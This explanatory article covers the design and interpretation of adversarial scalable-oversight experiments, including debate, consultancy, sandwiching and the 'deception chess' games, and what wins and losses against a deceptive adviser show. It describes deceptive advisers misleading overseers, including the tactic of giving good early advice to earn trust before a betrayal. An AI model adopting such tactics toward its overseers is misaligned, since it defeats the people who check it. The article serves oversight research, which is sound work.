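# Designing adversarial oversight experiments: what wins and losses against a deceptive adviser show

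## The parts of an adversarial oversight experiment

An adversarial oversight experiment tests whether a person or an AI model can reach the right answer with help from more knowledgeable advisers, at least one of whom may be trying to mislead them. These experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors.

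People may have to rely on AI advice that they cannot check, from systems that may not be honest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that oversight in everyday use is often one person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dependency trap": AI would help most where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but people need human judgement to establish that the AI is reliable there.

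Researchers can't test this situation directly, because if no one knows the answer to a question, no one can say whether the overseer got it right. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) also noted that no system of the time broadly exceeded human abilities. That obstacle shrinks as models improve, but the scoring problem remains. Researchers therefore choose questions whose answers they know and limit the overseer artificially by withholding a text, setting a short time limit, or recruiting people who have never studied the subject.

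### Roles, task and score

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which all the parts are easy to see. The overseer, called the judge in debate studies, had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story without having read it. Two advisers had the full text. The honest adviser argued for the right answer and the adversary for the wrong one. The overseer did not know which adviser was which. In each turn an adviser could write 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations that the software certified as genuine. On average, a whole round could expose at most 1.8% of the story.

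The skill gap is the difference in knowledge or ability between adviser and overseer. Here it consisted entirely of access to the text. Michael and colleagues could check that the gap was real because they asked overseers for their probabilities before any argument began. In 91% of debates, the overseer started between 45% and 55%, with no idea which side was right.

The task also needs an answer that is beyond serious dispute but hard to find by chance. The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. Most test readers given 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, and all those given unlimited time got them right.

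An experiment needs a measure of success, which can be finer than a count of right answers. Michael and colleagues scored each overseer by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the overseer gave the correct answer and t is the number of times the overseer chose to continue. An overseer who continues twice scores −0.42 with 80% on the correct answer, and −2.42 with 80% on the wrong one, which leaves 20% for the correct answer. Because the score is logarithmic, overseers get the best expected score by reporting their uncertainty honestly. The small penalty per round discourages them from continuing until the debate has revealed the whole story, which would close the skill gap.

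Overseers in these debates were right 84% of the time. That figure alone is little evidence that having two advisers argue helps, since overseers might have done as well with one. The experiment needed a comparison condition, a version with one element changed. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time, accuracy was 74%. The comparison is imperfect because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 and devised the single-adviser version only in June.

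Other researchers fill the same roles differently. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), the honest adviser watches a conversation between a person and a possibly misaligned model instead of arguing a side. After each turn, it either sends the person a private message or stays silent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, withheld no text. Their skill gap was between members of the public and Claude Opus 4.5, on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each overseer answered before and after reading the advisers' arguments, so the first answer served as a comparison. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

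Random guessing between two options is right 50% of the time, so the people who read a debate finished only modestly above chance. The low starting point is partly due to the design, since Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the overseers to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two AI agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements to convince a human, who decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One agent's gain is the other's loss. In one example, the agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice points out that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The human sees only the one line of argument that two strong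 advisers treated as decisive, not every consideration. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the paper says that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

They also gave a theoretical reason for hope, by analogy with the classes into which computer scientists sort problems by difficulty. Replace the human with a quick checking procedure H. In a two-statement debate on a question q, Alice wins if

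∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she has a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" and takes in harder questions. A checker who can only verify a single proposed answer reaches the class called NP. With a number of turns that may grow polynomially with the size of the question, and with perfect play, debate reaches PSPACE, which includes such problems as who wins a turn-limited game of Go. The result assumes perfect advisers and a checker that never slips, so it shows what debate could do in principle and leaves open how people fare. The paper's one experiment was small. The overseer was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate over which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

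Consultancy is the single-adviser condition that Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline for debate. The adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is right half of the time, and the overseer may ask questions. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can reward a model for sounding truthful when the raters cannot tell the difference. An overseer who believes everything the adviser says would score 50%, so the 74% that they found means that overseers caught many of the false arguments. In open consultancy the adviser chooses which answer to defend, and the same score could come from deference alone. The adviser model that Recchia and colleagues used was right on 75% of the questions, so an overseer who always agreed with it would score 75%.

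Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways to help the less able group reproduce the more able group's judgements. People who cannot program might try to get a coding model to perform as well as it does after training by expert engineers. People who know only one of two languages might try to get expert-quality translations from a model. In the version Bowman and colleagues set out, the experts take no part until the end, when they grade the outcome. The non-experts are then in roughly the position everyone would be in with a more capable model, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they were fooled.

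Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified form of this with a chat assistant and two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which draws on specialist exams, and QuALITY with a five-minute limit. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
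| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, though Recchia and colleagues later traced part of this gain to knowledge that the participants had and the model lacked. Bowman and colleagues list other limits. They dropped the best unaided performer from each of the two groups of five, because those two people already outscored the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, feedback which no real overseer would have. More importantly for this subject, the assistant made mistakes, but nobody had set it to deceive. Sandwiching supplies the known answer and the limited overseer, and an adversarial experiment has to add the adversary. Michael and colleagues did this, and they call their design a variant of sandwiching.

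### The chess proposal

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training two kinds of chess oracle to advise a much weaker player. In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can act on the world only by sending and receiving messages. One kind is trained to help the player win, and the other to make the player lose by giving bad advice that looks good. The player gets one at random and knows the probability of getting each kind, but not which one they have. A deceptive oracle is likely enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it, so the player can benefit only by telling good advice from bad.

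The proposal involves training a player, two advisers and an opponent. Miller and colleagues wanted the opponent to be as strong as the player is without advice, which makes any benefit from the adviser easier to detect. They also suggested that the player choose a move before seeing the advice, and then be allowed only to keep that move or switch to a suggested one. This leaves a record of when the advice changed a decision. Most of all, they wanted to find the probability of an adviser being friendly below which the player does best to ignore it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for oversight than one of 20%.

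The count would have to exclude positions where even blind trust is sensible. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which. A guess succeeds one time in ten, so a player should obey an adviser with a 15% chance of being friendly, and obeying is not evidence about the player's judgement. A nearly lost chess position is similar.

A second door game shows how an adversary can earn trust by giving good advice first. The player opens two doors, one after the other, with advice before each. One door hides a great prize and another a small one. Provided friendly advisers are not too rare, a friendly adviser will point to the great prize at once. An adversary never would, because nothing it could do later would make up for the player's gain, so its first piece of advice reveals it. But if the game also has a trap that works only when opened second, and that takes away much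 more than the great prize is worth, the adversary can point to the great prize first and try to lead the player to the trap second. Good early advice then no longer shows that the adviser is friendly.

Chess suits the purpose partly because superhuman advisers already exist. According to the University at Buffalo course notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), only 13 people have ever held an official rating of 2800 or more, while chess-playing programs, called engines, reach above 3600. Engines can also grade each move by how much it worsens the position, usually in hundredths of a pawn, so an experimenter can score every piece of advice and every decision to accept it, as well as the final result. People have since played a version with human advisers, one honest and two deceptive, in *Deception Chess* (2023). Miller and colleagues worried that AI developers who outsmart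 a chess oracle might conclude that they could safely handle a powerful general one.

### Ratings and expected scores

The ratings above are Elo ratings, and they turn a difference in strength into a prediction:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − player)/400))

A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. For a player rated 200 points below the opponent, the exponent is 200/400 = 0.5, ten to that power is about 3.16, and the expected score is 1/4.16, or 0.24. This is an average and not quite the chance of winning, because 24 wins in 100 games would produce it, and so would 14 wins and 20 draws. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, in CHANCE, explains that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so the scale can be used outside chess. *Debate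 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who used Elo gaps to compare four oversight games and found that the overseer's success fell in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger.

The Elo formula can also express the value of honest advice in rating points. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) set two engines rated 1500 against each other and let a helper rated 3190 dictate a few of White's moves, averaging each result over a million games. White scored 0.515 with no help, 0.705 with one well-timed move and 0.822 with two, gains of roughly 140 and 255 points over no help. One move at a random moment gave 0.512, no improvement, so timing accounted for nearly all of the gain. Keren's weak engine obeyed every instruction, however, while an overseer who suspects the adviser may refuse the move that matters.

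Suppose an overseer rated 200 points below the baseline opponent plays a game with an adviser of unknown loyalty and loses. An adversary may have talked the overseer out of a good move, or an honest adviser may have offered the right move to an overseer who no longer trusted it. The advice may also have made no difference, since a player of that strength has an expected score of only 0.24 without advice. The score is zero in each case, so the experimenter cannot tell from this loss alone which of these happened.

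## Working out what a win and a loss would each show

A lost game with several possible causes can still be evidence, because some of those causes are more common when the oversight method is bad. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

Let S be the hypothesis that the oversight method holds against the adversary we fear, usually a future AI system more capable than any adviser in the experiment. With the bar read as "given", a win favours S by

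P(win | S) / P(win | not S),

and a loss counts against S by

P(loss | not S) / P(loss | S).

The ratio is the factor by which a result should change someone's odds. A reviewer who thinks S is as likely to be true as false starts at odds of 1 to 1. A result that favours S by 4 to 1 makes the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, quotes Richard Royall, a leading advocate of likelihood ratios, who called a ratio of 4 "only weak evidence" and a ratio above 22 at least moderately strong.

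### A weak and a strong adversary

Suppose the adversary is weak, perhaps a volunteer with no practice at deceiving people. An overseer will usually beat them even with a poor method. Say, for illustration, that the overseer wins 95% of the time if S is true and 80% of the time if S is false. A win then favours S by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19 to 1, and a loss counts against S by 0.20/0.05, or 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, a win raises the probability of S to 54%, while a loss lowers it to 20%.

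A win here is weak evidence because wins are common whichever hypothesis is true. Even if a good method never failed, a win would count only 1/0.80, or 1.25 to 1, in favor of S. A loss can be much stronger evidence. If a good method lost to the weak adversary only once in a hundred games, a loss would count 20 to 1 against S.

Most games in this experiment will also end in a win, the less informative result. An experimenter who starts at even odds between the two hypotheses should expect a win in seven games out of eight. Eight independent wins together give a likelihood ratio of about 4 to 1, and a single loss cancels that evidence.

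Now suppose the adversary is strong, so that the overseer wins 80% of the time if S is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A win then favours S by 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1, and a loss counts against S by the same ratio. A win is far more informative than it was with the weak adversary, while a loss has the same weight as before.

### Unrelated losses and unearned wins

Overseers also lose for reasons unrelated to deception, such as misunderstanding the rules. Suppose this happens in 30% of games, equally often whether S is true or false, and that the remaining 70% go as before. Against the weak adversary, the overseer now wins 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of games if S is true and 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% if it is false. Both figures have shrunk by the same factor, so a win still favours S by 1.19 to 1. But the chance of a loss is now 33.5% if S is true and 44% if it is false, so a loss counts against S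 by only 1.3 to 1, down from 4 to 1.

Luck can make wins weaker evidence in the same way. Suppose that in 30% of games the overseer wins whatever the advisers do, because the opponent plays badly or the overseer guesses well. Against the strong adversary, the weight of a win then falls from 4 to 1.95, while the weight of a loss stays at 4.

| Experiment | Win if S is true | Win if S is false | Weight of a win for S | Weight of a loss against S |
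|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak adversary | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 4.00 |
| Weak, 30% unrelated losses | 66.5% | 56% | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Weak, 30% unearned wins | 96.5% | 86% | 1.12 | 4.00 |
| Strong adversary | 80% | 20% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Strong, 30% unrelated losses | 56% | 14% | 4.00 | 1.95 |
| Strong, 30% unearned wins | 86% | 44% | 1.95 | 4.00 |

A loss is weak evidence if the overseer could have lost for unrelated reasons, so a designer who hopes to learn from losses should provide clear rules and enough time. Lucky or unearned wins make wins less informative, and a designer who hopes to learn from wins should make sure that an overseer fooled by the adversary actually loses. The worst case in the table is a weak adversary with unrelated losses, because neither result would change anyone's views much.

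Whether a cause of loss is unrelated depends on the wording of S. Overseers of real AI systems will also be short of time and confused about the task. A loss through confusion therefore counts against S if S is the claim that ordinary overseers under ordinary pressure will decide correctly, but not if S is only the claim that a deceptive adviser cannot talk a competent overseer into a wrong decision. Some cases are mixed, as when an honest adviser offers to explain the rules and the overseer, suspecting a trick, refuses. The designer should settle the wording before the first game, because afterwards a defender of the method can pick whichever reading excuses the loss.

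The first game of *Deception Chess* shows how hard it can be to tell whether an overseer earned a win. The overseer, Alex, beat a chess program with advice from one honest adviser and two liars. At move 21, the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move. One of the liars privately thought this was the best move but invented a warning that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed the warning and played something safer. Computer analysis after the game showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a possibly losing blunder.

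The chess program then gave away a pawn for nothing and made further simple mistakes. The liar who had invented the warning had been giving mostly good advice in order to betray Alex later, but the game ended before the chance came. At the end Alex was 70% confident that this liar was the honest adviser.

Alex deserves some credit for the win. He had decided to judge the moves rather than the advisers, and to avoid positions that looked risky even when advisers pressed for them. He reported that judging a suggested move was much easier than finding one. But the program's collapse would probably have let a less careful player win too, which makes P(win | not S) high and the win weak evidence for S. The organiser called the result a positive update, with reservations about the small skill gap and the short time limit. The liar thought it showed little about a superhuman AI.

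### When a loss to a weak adversary is damning

If the overseer loses to a weak adversary, the method seems hopeless against a strong one. The worked example reflects this intuition by giving a good method only a 5% chance of losing to a weak adversary. The argument for keeping that figure low is that a stronger adversary can do whatever a weaker one can, so a method that works against the stronger adversary must work at least as well against the weaker one.

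If each adversary uses whichever of its strategies leaves the overseer with the lowest chance of winning, and the strong adversary has all of the weak one's strategies and some more, then the overseer's chance of winning cannot be higher against the strong adversary than against the weak one. This holds only if the overseer, the honest adviser and the task stay the same.

The honest adviser may well improve too. In a debate between two copies of one model, a more capable model makes both sides better, and there is some evidence that stronger advisers can help the overseer. A method that fails with two mediocre advisers could therefore work with two excellent ones, because the honest one would be able to expose the lie.

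Strength may also be specific to a skill. An AI that plays better chess than any person might still be a worse liar than a practised human, and so be unable to do everything the human adversary did. The liar quoted above suggested that if AI abilities grow gradually, social deception may be among the last skills at which AI becomes superhuman. This is one player's guess, but the possibility leaves a real gap in the argument, so an experimenter who calls an adversary "stronger" needs to specify the skill.

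An adversary with more options can also choose badly among them. In *Deception Chess*, the patient liar judged afterwards that the other liar's more aggressive approach had worked better. The overseer may also behave differently against an adviser known to be very capable, for instance by refusing any plan it cannot check.

Suppose such considerations raise the chance that a good method loses to the weak adversary from 5% to 15%. The weight of a loss then falls from 4 to 1.33 (0.20/0.15), about as far as the unrelated losses lowered it. So a loss to a weak adversary is strong evidence against a method only if the designer can defend the claim that the feared situation differs from the experiment in the adversary's strength but not in any way that helps the overseer.

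### Falsification

The idea that failures can teach more than successes is central to Karl Popper's philosophy. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he derived it from the logic of universal statements. Seeing any number of white swans doesn't prove that all swans are white, but seeing one swan of another colour disproves it. A theory that passes a test is supported only provisionally, because a later test may refute it.

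The claim "an overseer using this method never loses" has this form, since one loss contradicts it and no run of wins can prove it. S in the worked example is a weaker claim. It allows the overseer to lose 5% of games to the weak adversary and 20% to the strong one, so no single loss contradicts it. Losses to the weak adversary carry more weight than wins because of the particular probabilities in the example, and this difference disappears when the adversary is strong. Citing falsification to argue that losses are always more informative than wins confuses a claim about every game with a claim about how often the overseer wins.

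In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) conceded that no one can conclusively disprove even a universal claim, because a defender can always say that the results are unreliable or that the conflict is only apparent. Mayo traces the difficulty to the physicist Pierre Duhem. Scientists derive a prediction from a hypothesis together with many other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong but not which one. In an oversight experiment, the other assumptions include that the overseer understood the rules, that the honest adviser knew the right answer, and that the scoring was correct. The 30% of unrelated losses in the example are cases where something other than the hypothesis failed.

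Forbidding all excuses would rule out some true ones. Popper proposed accepting an added assumption only if it makes the theory more testable. "The overseer misunderstood the rules" can meet this standard, because it predicts fewer losses when the team teaches new overseers the rules properly, checks that they know them, and plays again. If an explanation would fit any future result equally well, the loss should still count. Popper made one exception, for the assumption that an observation nobody can repeat may have been an error.

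### Severe tests

Mayo builds on Popper's remark that a theory gains support by surviving severe tests, an idea she says he never adequately defined. She requires, at minimum, that a result not count as evidence for a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement whether or not the claim was true. She calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". Mayo (2024) also states the requirement positively, saying that evidence for a claim C requires C to pass "a test that would probably have found C flawed, just if it is".

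How much a win shows depends on the chance that the overseer would have lost if S were false. Against the weak adversary this chance was 20%, so the experiment would have missed a bad method four times in five. Against the strong adversary it was 80%. A team that reports a win should be able to state and defend this number.

The words "just if it is" matter because making a test harder improves it only if bad methods' chance of winning falls by a larger proportion than good methods' chance. When 30% of overseers lose through confusion, the chance of losing to the weak adversary if S is false rises from 20% to 44%. The test is no more severe, because confusion reduces the chance of winning by the same proportion for good and bad methods, and the likelihood ratio of a win stays at 1.19.

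Mayo gives an everyday example of how to establish that an instrument has this property. She weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip, and all three show a gain of about four pounds. The scales also respond correctly when she picks up three one-pound books. It would be a strange coincidence if they all measured the books correctly but mismeasured her weight gain. The books can be used to check the scales because their weight is already known. An oversight experiment needs a similar check, such as a method already known to be useless, against which the adversary ought to succeed.

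Mayo and the advocates of likelihood ratios disagree about hypotheses formed after seeing the data. In Royall's own example, someone shuffles a deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. That draw is certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and has a probability of 1/52 if the deck is normal, so the ratio favours the trick deck by 52 to 1. Any other card would have favoured a matching trick deck just as strongly. Royall accepted this and said that the trick deck should start with a very low probability. Mayo objects that the ratio doesn't account for the procedure, which was bound to find a trick deck whatever card came up.

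Her point matters when reading the transcript of a win. In a long discussion among advisers, a reader can nearly always find some habit of the overseer's that seems to explain the result, and a hypothesis based on that habit will fit the game very well. The calculations for S avoid this problem only because the experimenter states S, and the probabilities that go with it, before anyone plays. Testing an explanation that comes from the transcript requires new games.

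### Assay sensitivity

Medical researchers meet a similar problem when a trial finds no difference between a drug and a placebo. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of an international guideline, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a drug fails to beat the placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have detected its effect. A trial with a third group that takes a drug already known to work can separate these explanations. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the new drug probably does not work.

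The guideline's advice on harms applies even more closely to oversight experiments. To show that a drug does not cause a certain side effect, researchers have to know that the trial would have revealed the effect if it had occurred, so the trial should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it. A win against a deceptive adviser is likewise a finding that a harm did not occur. To interpret it, the experimenter needs evidence that, on the same task, the same adviser misleads overseers who lack the method. If overseers without the method also win nearly every time, the experiment shows little about the method.

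The FDA's list of faults that hide real differences in a drug trial includes patients not taking the treatment and patients who would have recovered anyway, which leaves the drug no room to help. An oversight experiment can hide real differences in similar ways, if the adversary makes no real attempt to deceive or if the overseers can manage the task unaided. Even a well-run experiment can miss a real difference. For conditions such as depression and anxiety, well-run trials cannot regularly show that drugs known to be effective beat a placebo.

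The guideline also covers researchers' incentives to run a trial carefully. Researchers who hope to show a difference have a strong reason to be careful, because careless work tends to hide it. When they hope to show no difference, much of the same carelessness helps them. Carelessness about the adversary similarly helps a team that hopes to show that its oversight method works, because overseers win more easily against an adversary that makes little effort. A team that hopes to show that oversight fails can benefit from confused overseers. Reviewers should look hardest at whichever part of the experiment would, if done badly, have favored the team's preferred result.

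An experiment that finds a difference shows that it can detect one. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate improved people's answers and a single adviser did not. The gain from debate shows that people's answers to these questions could be improved, which makes the lack of gain from a single adviser easier to interpret. But the two groups started at different levels of accuracy, which weakens the comparison.

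### Whether it can happen and how often

One case can show that something is possible. If an adversary talks an overseer into a wrong decision while the overseer is using the method correctly, the method can fail. This is true no matter how many games the team played first, and even if they chose this game because it was dramatic. A win can also show that something is possible, such as that an overseer can beat a given adversary, but luck is harder to rule out.

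The case does have to be genuine. Popper wrote that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science", and he counted a theory as falsified only when researchers had found a reproducible effect. Mayo gives the example of kuru, a fatal brain disease in New Guinea, which led researchers to an infectious agent that seemed to consist only of protein. Biologists held that every infectious agent contained nucleic acid, the material of genes, and Stanley Prusiner at first thought he had made a mistake. But the result kept recurring, and experiments that transmitted the disease to animals eventually established it. Researchers can check an oversight failure in a similar way, by having new overseers face the same argument under the same conditions. If none of them is deceived, the original loss may have been an accident.

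A single game leaves a method's failure rate very uncertain. A loss is 90% likely if the method fails 90% of the time and 50% likely if it fails half the time, so one loss favours the higher rate by only 1.8 to 1. If the researchers played until someone was fooled and then published that game, the loss is almost no evidence about the rate, because any imperfect method would eventually have produced one. A short run of wins is only slightly better evidence, since a method that fails in 14% of games has about a 5% chance of winning twenty in a row.

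How people will use the method determines whether it matters more that deception can succeed at all or how often it does. If a single successful deception would be catastrophic, showing that one is possible may be enough reason not to rely on the method as the only safeguard. If people can detect and repair mistakes, they need to know how often deception succeeds. The rate also matters when one deception would be catastrophic, because the risk accumulates over many decisions. An overseer with a 1% chance of being deceived on each of 100 independent decisions has about a 63% chance of being deceived at least once.

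## Choosing the opponent or task on which the overseer is scored

How often an overseer wins depends partly on how hard the task would be without any advice. In a game, the designer sets this difficulty by choosing the baseline opponent, the player whom the overseer has to beat. Two chess games from 2023 show how much this choice affects what a result means.

### The deception chess games

In a 2023 Facebook post, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested giving chess players advice from three experts, two of whom are lying, and seeing whether the players improve. The experiment represents a problem with relying on AI systems to work out how to make more advanced AI safe, as some people hope to do. Someone would have to judge the systems' proposals without knowing whether the systems were honest.

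In *Lying to chess players for alignment* (2023), Zane, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, offered to organise a chess experiment and asked for volunteers for three roles. Player A, the overseer, would hear the advice and choose the moves. Player B, the baseline opponent, would be better than A but worse than the advisers. Three advisers would fill the third role. Chance would decide which of them was honest after all three had joined, so that A could not know.

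Zane banned chess engines because the advisers had to explain their own reasoning, and someone repeating an engine's move could often only guess at the reasons for it. Zane also banned test games. A reader had pointed out that A could make the advisers play the position out against each other and copy the winner, since even a liar can only win by making good moves. But nobody can safely test a plan for safe AI this way before relying on it. Another reader replied that the ban has no clear boundary, because two advisers who argue about what happens after each move are already playing the game. Zane agreed that this was a problem and considered limiting the advisers' replies or the time. The problem comes from chess itself, where an honest adviser can often demonstrate a point in a few moves. That is rarely possible with a long research plan, so a win at chess may overstate how well people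 would do with one.

Zane first meant B to be a person. A reader suggested a computer program set to a fixed level, which would play at the same strength in every game, and Zane adopted the idea at once.

For the first game, which *Deception Chess* describes, Zane wanted a B who would beat A every time and lose to the advisers every time, but the players' ratings were too close together for that. Alex, the overseer (A), was rated roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers were rated 1500 to 1600. By the Elo formula, a player needs a lead of about 510 points to score 95%. For B to score 95% against A, and the advisers to do the same against B, A and the advisers would have to be more than 1,000 points apart. They were about 700 apart. The group settled on Komodo 12, a program that Chess.com listed at 1600 but Zane put at 1200 to 1300.

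The game was limited to one three-hour sitting, and the group used about two and a half hours. The advisers and Alex talked in a shared chat. White's first big mistake came at move 17, when a liar suggested a pawn advance and the honest adviser overlooked the reply. Alex noted who had recommended it. At move 30, when the program's position was already collapsing, the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice to reach a simpler ending that he considered won. Everyone found the sacrifice suspicious, and Alex played another move. Both liars conceded a few moves later.

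How strongly this win suggests that the advice helped depends on the program's strength, and the program's collapse makes Zane's estimate of that doubtful. Using that estimate and the middle of each range, Alex's expected score would have been 0.09 without help and 0.85 if he had played as well as his advisers, so a win favours the second possibility by about 9 to 1. If the program was really playing at 900, the expected scores become 0.43 and 0.98, and a win favours the second possibility by only 2.3 to 1.

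The second game had a wider skill gap. Max, the overseer, was new to chess. The honest adviser and the two liars were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and B was Komodo 10, officially rated 1400 but probably weaker. The time limit was again three hours, and the players used a little over two.

Max misread chess notation at least once and played a move nobody had suggested. At move 17 the honest adviser strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed the liars. At move 22 one of the liars told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder, but Max was worried about the clock and captured immediately. He lost his queen, and the program checkmated him on move 34. Participants and readers later disagreed about how much of his loss was due to deception.

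Max was sure, correctly, that the adviser who had recommended the capture was lying. He had not realised that there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he identified the other with 90% confidence. Alex had won despite trusting the wrong adviser. Identifying liars and making good decisions are evidently different skills, so an experiment that scored only the first could have ranked Max and Alex in the wrong order.

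The loss is very weak evidence that the advice harmed Max. Suppose a newcomer is rated 600 points below the program. His expected score without advice is 0.03, so he would have lost about 97 games in 100 anyway. Even if deception made a loss certain, the likelihood ratio for harm over no effect would be only 1/0.97, or about 1.03.

The loss is better evidence that the advice did not help much. A player of the advisers' strength would score about 0.95 against an opponent 500 points weaker, so the loss counts roughly 18 to 1 against the idea that Max was playing at their level. A beginner with one honest adviser out of three could never realistically have hoped to play that well. Zane planned longer games with more people but never organised a third game.

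### A weaker opponent or a stronger one

After the first game, a reader questioned the rule that B must be stronger than A, which Zane had added to Yudkowsky's suggestion. If B is weaker than A, a win proves little because A would probably have won without advice, but a loss proves more because bad advice has apparently made A lose to someone A normally beats. The reader proposed running both versions, perhaps without telling A which kind of opponent they faced.

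Elo ratings make the argument exact. Suppose A is rated 1000. A plays like someone rated 1400 if A makes good use of the advice, like someone rated 600 if the liars succeed, and still at 1000 if the advice makes no difference. If we ignore draws, A's expected score is A's chance of winning.

| B's rating | A wins if advice is useful | A wins if advice has no effect | A wins if deception succeeds | Weight of a win for useful advice | Weight of a loss for harmful deception |
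|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 97% | 76% | 24% | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 1000 | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1200 | 76% | 24% | 3% | 3.2 | 1.3 |

The weights in the last two columns are likelihood ratios that compare each hypothesis with the advice having no effect. When B is rated 1200, a win favours useful advice by 0.76/0.24, or 3.2 to 1. A loss favours harmful deception by only 0.97/0.76, or 1.3 to 1, because A would probably have lost without advisers. When B is rated 800, the two ratios swap.

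The difference grows quickly over several games. Three straight losses to the weak B favour harmful deception by about 32 to 1, while it takes thirteen straight losses to the strong B to pass 20 to 1. A deceived player will sometimes beat the weak B, so a real series would usually take longer than three games. If the deception does lower A's playing strength by 400 points, reaching 20 to 1 takes roughly five games on average against the weak B and seventeen against the strong one.

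Losses to the strong B are still evidence about whether the advice is useful. A would lose 76% of the time if the advice had no effect and 24% of the time if it helped, so each loss counts 3.2 to 1 against useful advice. A run of losses therefore shows fairly soon that A is not benefiting, but not that the liars are succeeding, since A might have done just as badly by ignoring every adviser.

The same reasoning limits how much a single result can show on any task. A win can favour helpful advice over advice with no effect by a factor of at most 1 divided by the overseer's unaided chance of success. A loss can favour harmful advice over advice with no effect by at most 1 divided by the unaided chance of failure. If the overseer succeeds 90% of the time alone, a single loss can favour harm by up to 10 to 1, but a single win is almost no evidence of benefit (at most about 1.1 to 1).

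Games between chess engines give some support to the assumed gain of 400 points. In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) let a strong helper choose up to four well-timed moves for an engine playing an equal opponent. This raised the engine's average score from 0.51 to 0.91, equivalent to a lead of about 400 points. People would probably gain less, because they are worse at turning a good position into a win. Keren suggests subtracting about 0.08 from the score for human players, which would leave a gain of around 275 points.

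The assumed loss of 400 points has no such support, and I chose it only to match the gain.

If deception lowers player A's rating by only 200 points, it makes A 2.1 times as likely to lose to the weak opponent, B, but only 1.2 times as likely to lose to a strong B. The weak B is therefore still the better test of harm.

### Two different questions

A strong B tests whether an overseer can gain anything from untrusted advice, and a weak B tests whether the advice can leave the overseer worse off than ignoring it. An oversight method could do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, an overseer who rejects every suggestion would do very well against a weak B, because the advice never harms them, but would fail against a strong B, because they never benefit from it.

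The strong B better represents situations where people need AI help because they would probably fail without it, while the weak B better represents an organisation that already makes some decision well and is considering adding an AI adviser. Zane's choice of the strong B therefore fits the problem that Yudkowsky had in mind. However, a loss then provides little evidence about whether the advice does harm, since an overseer who already loses 76% of games can't do much worse.

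A strong opponent also makes blind trust more attractive. Suppose A picks one of the three advisers at random and always obeys that adviser, gaining 400 points if the adviser is honest and losing 400 if not. Against the strong B, A then wins 27% of games, slightly more than the 24% A would win alone. Against the weak B, the same policy cuts A's wins from 76% to 48%. With a single adviser, obeying raises A's win rate against the strong B if the chance that the adviser is honest is above 29%, and against the weak B only if it is above 71%.

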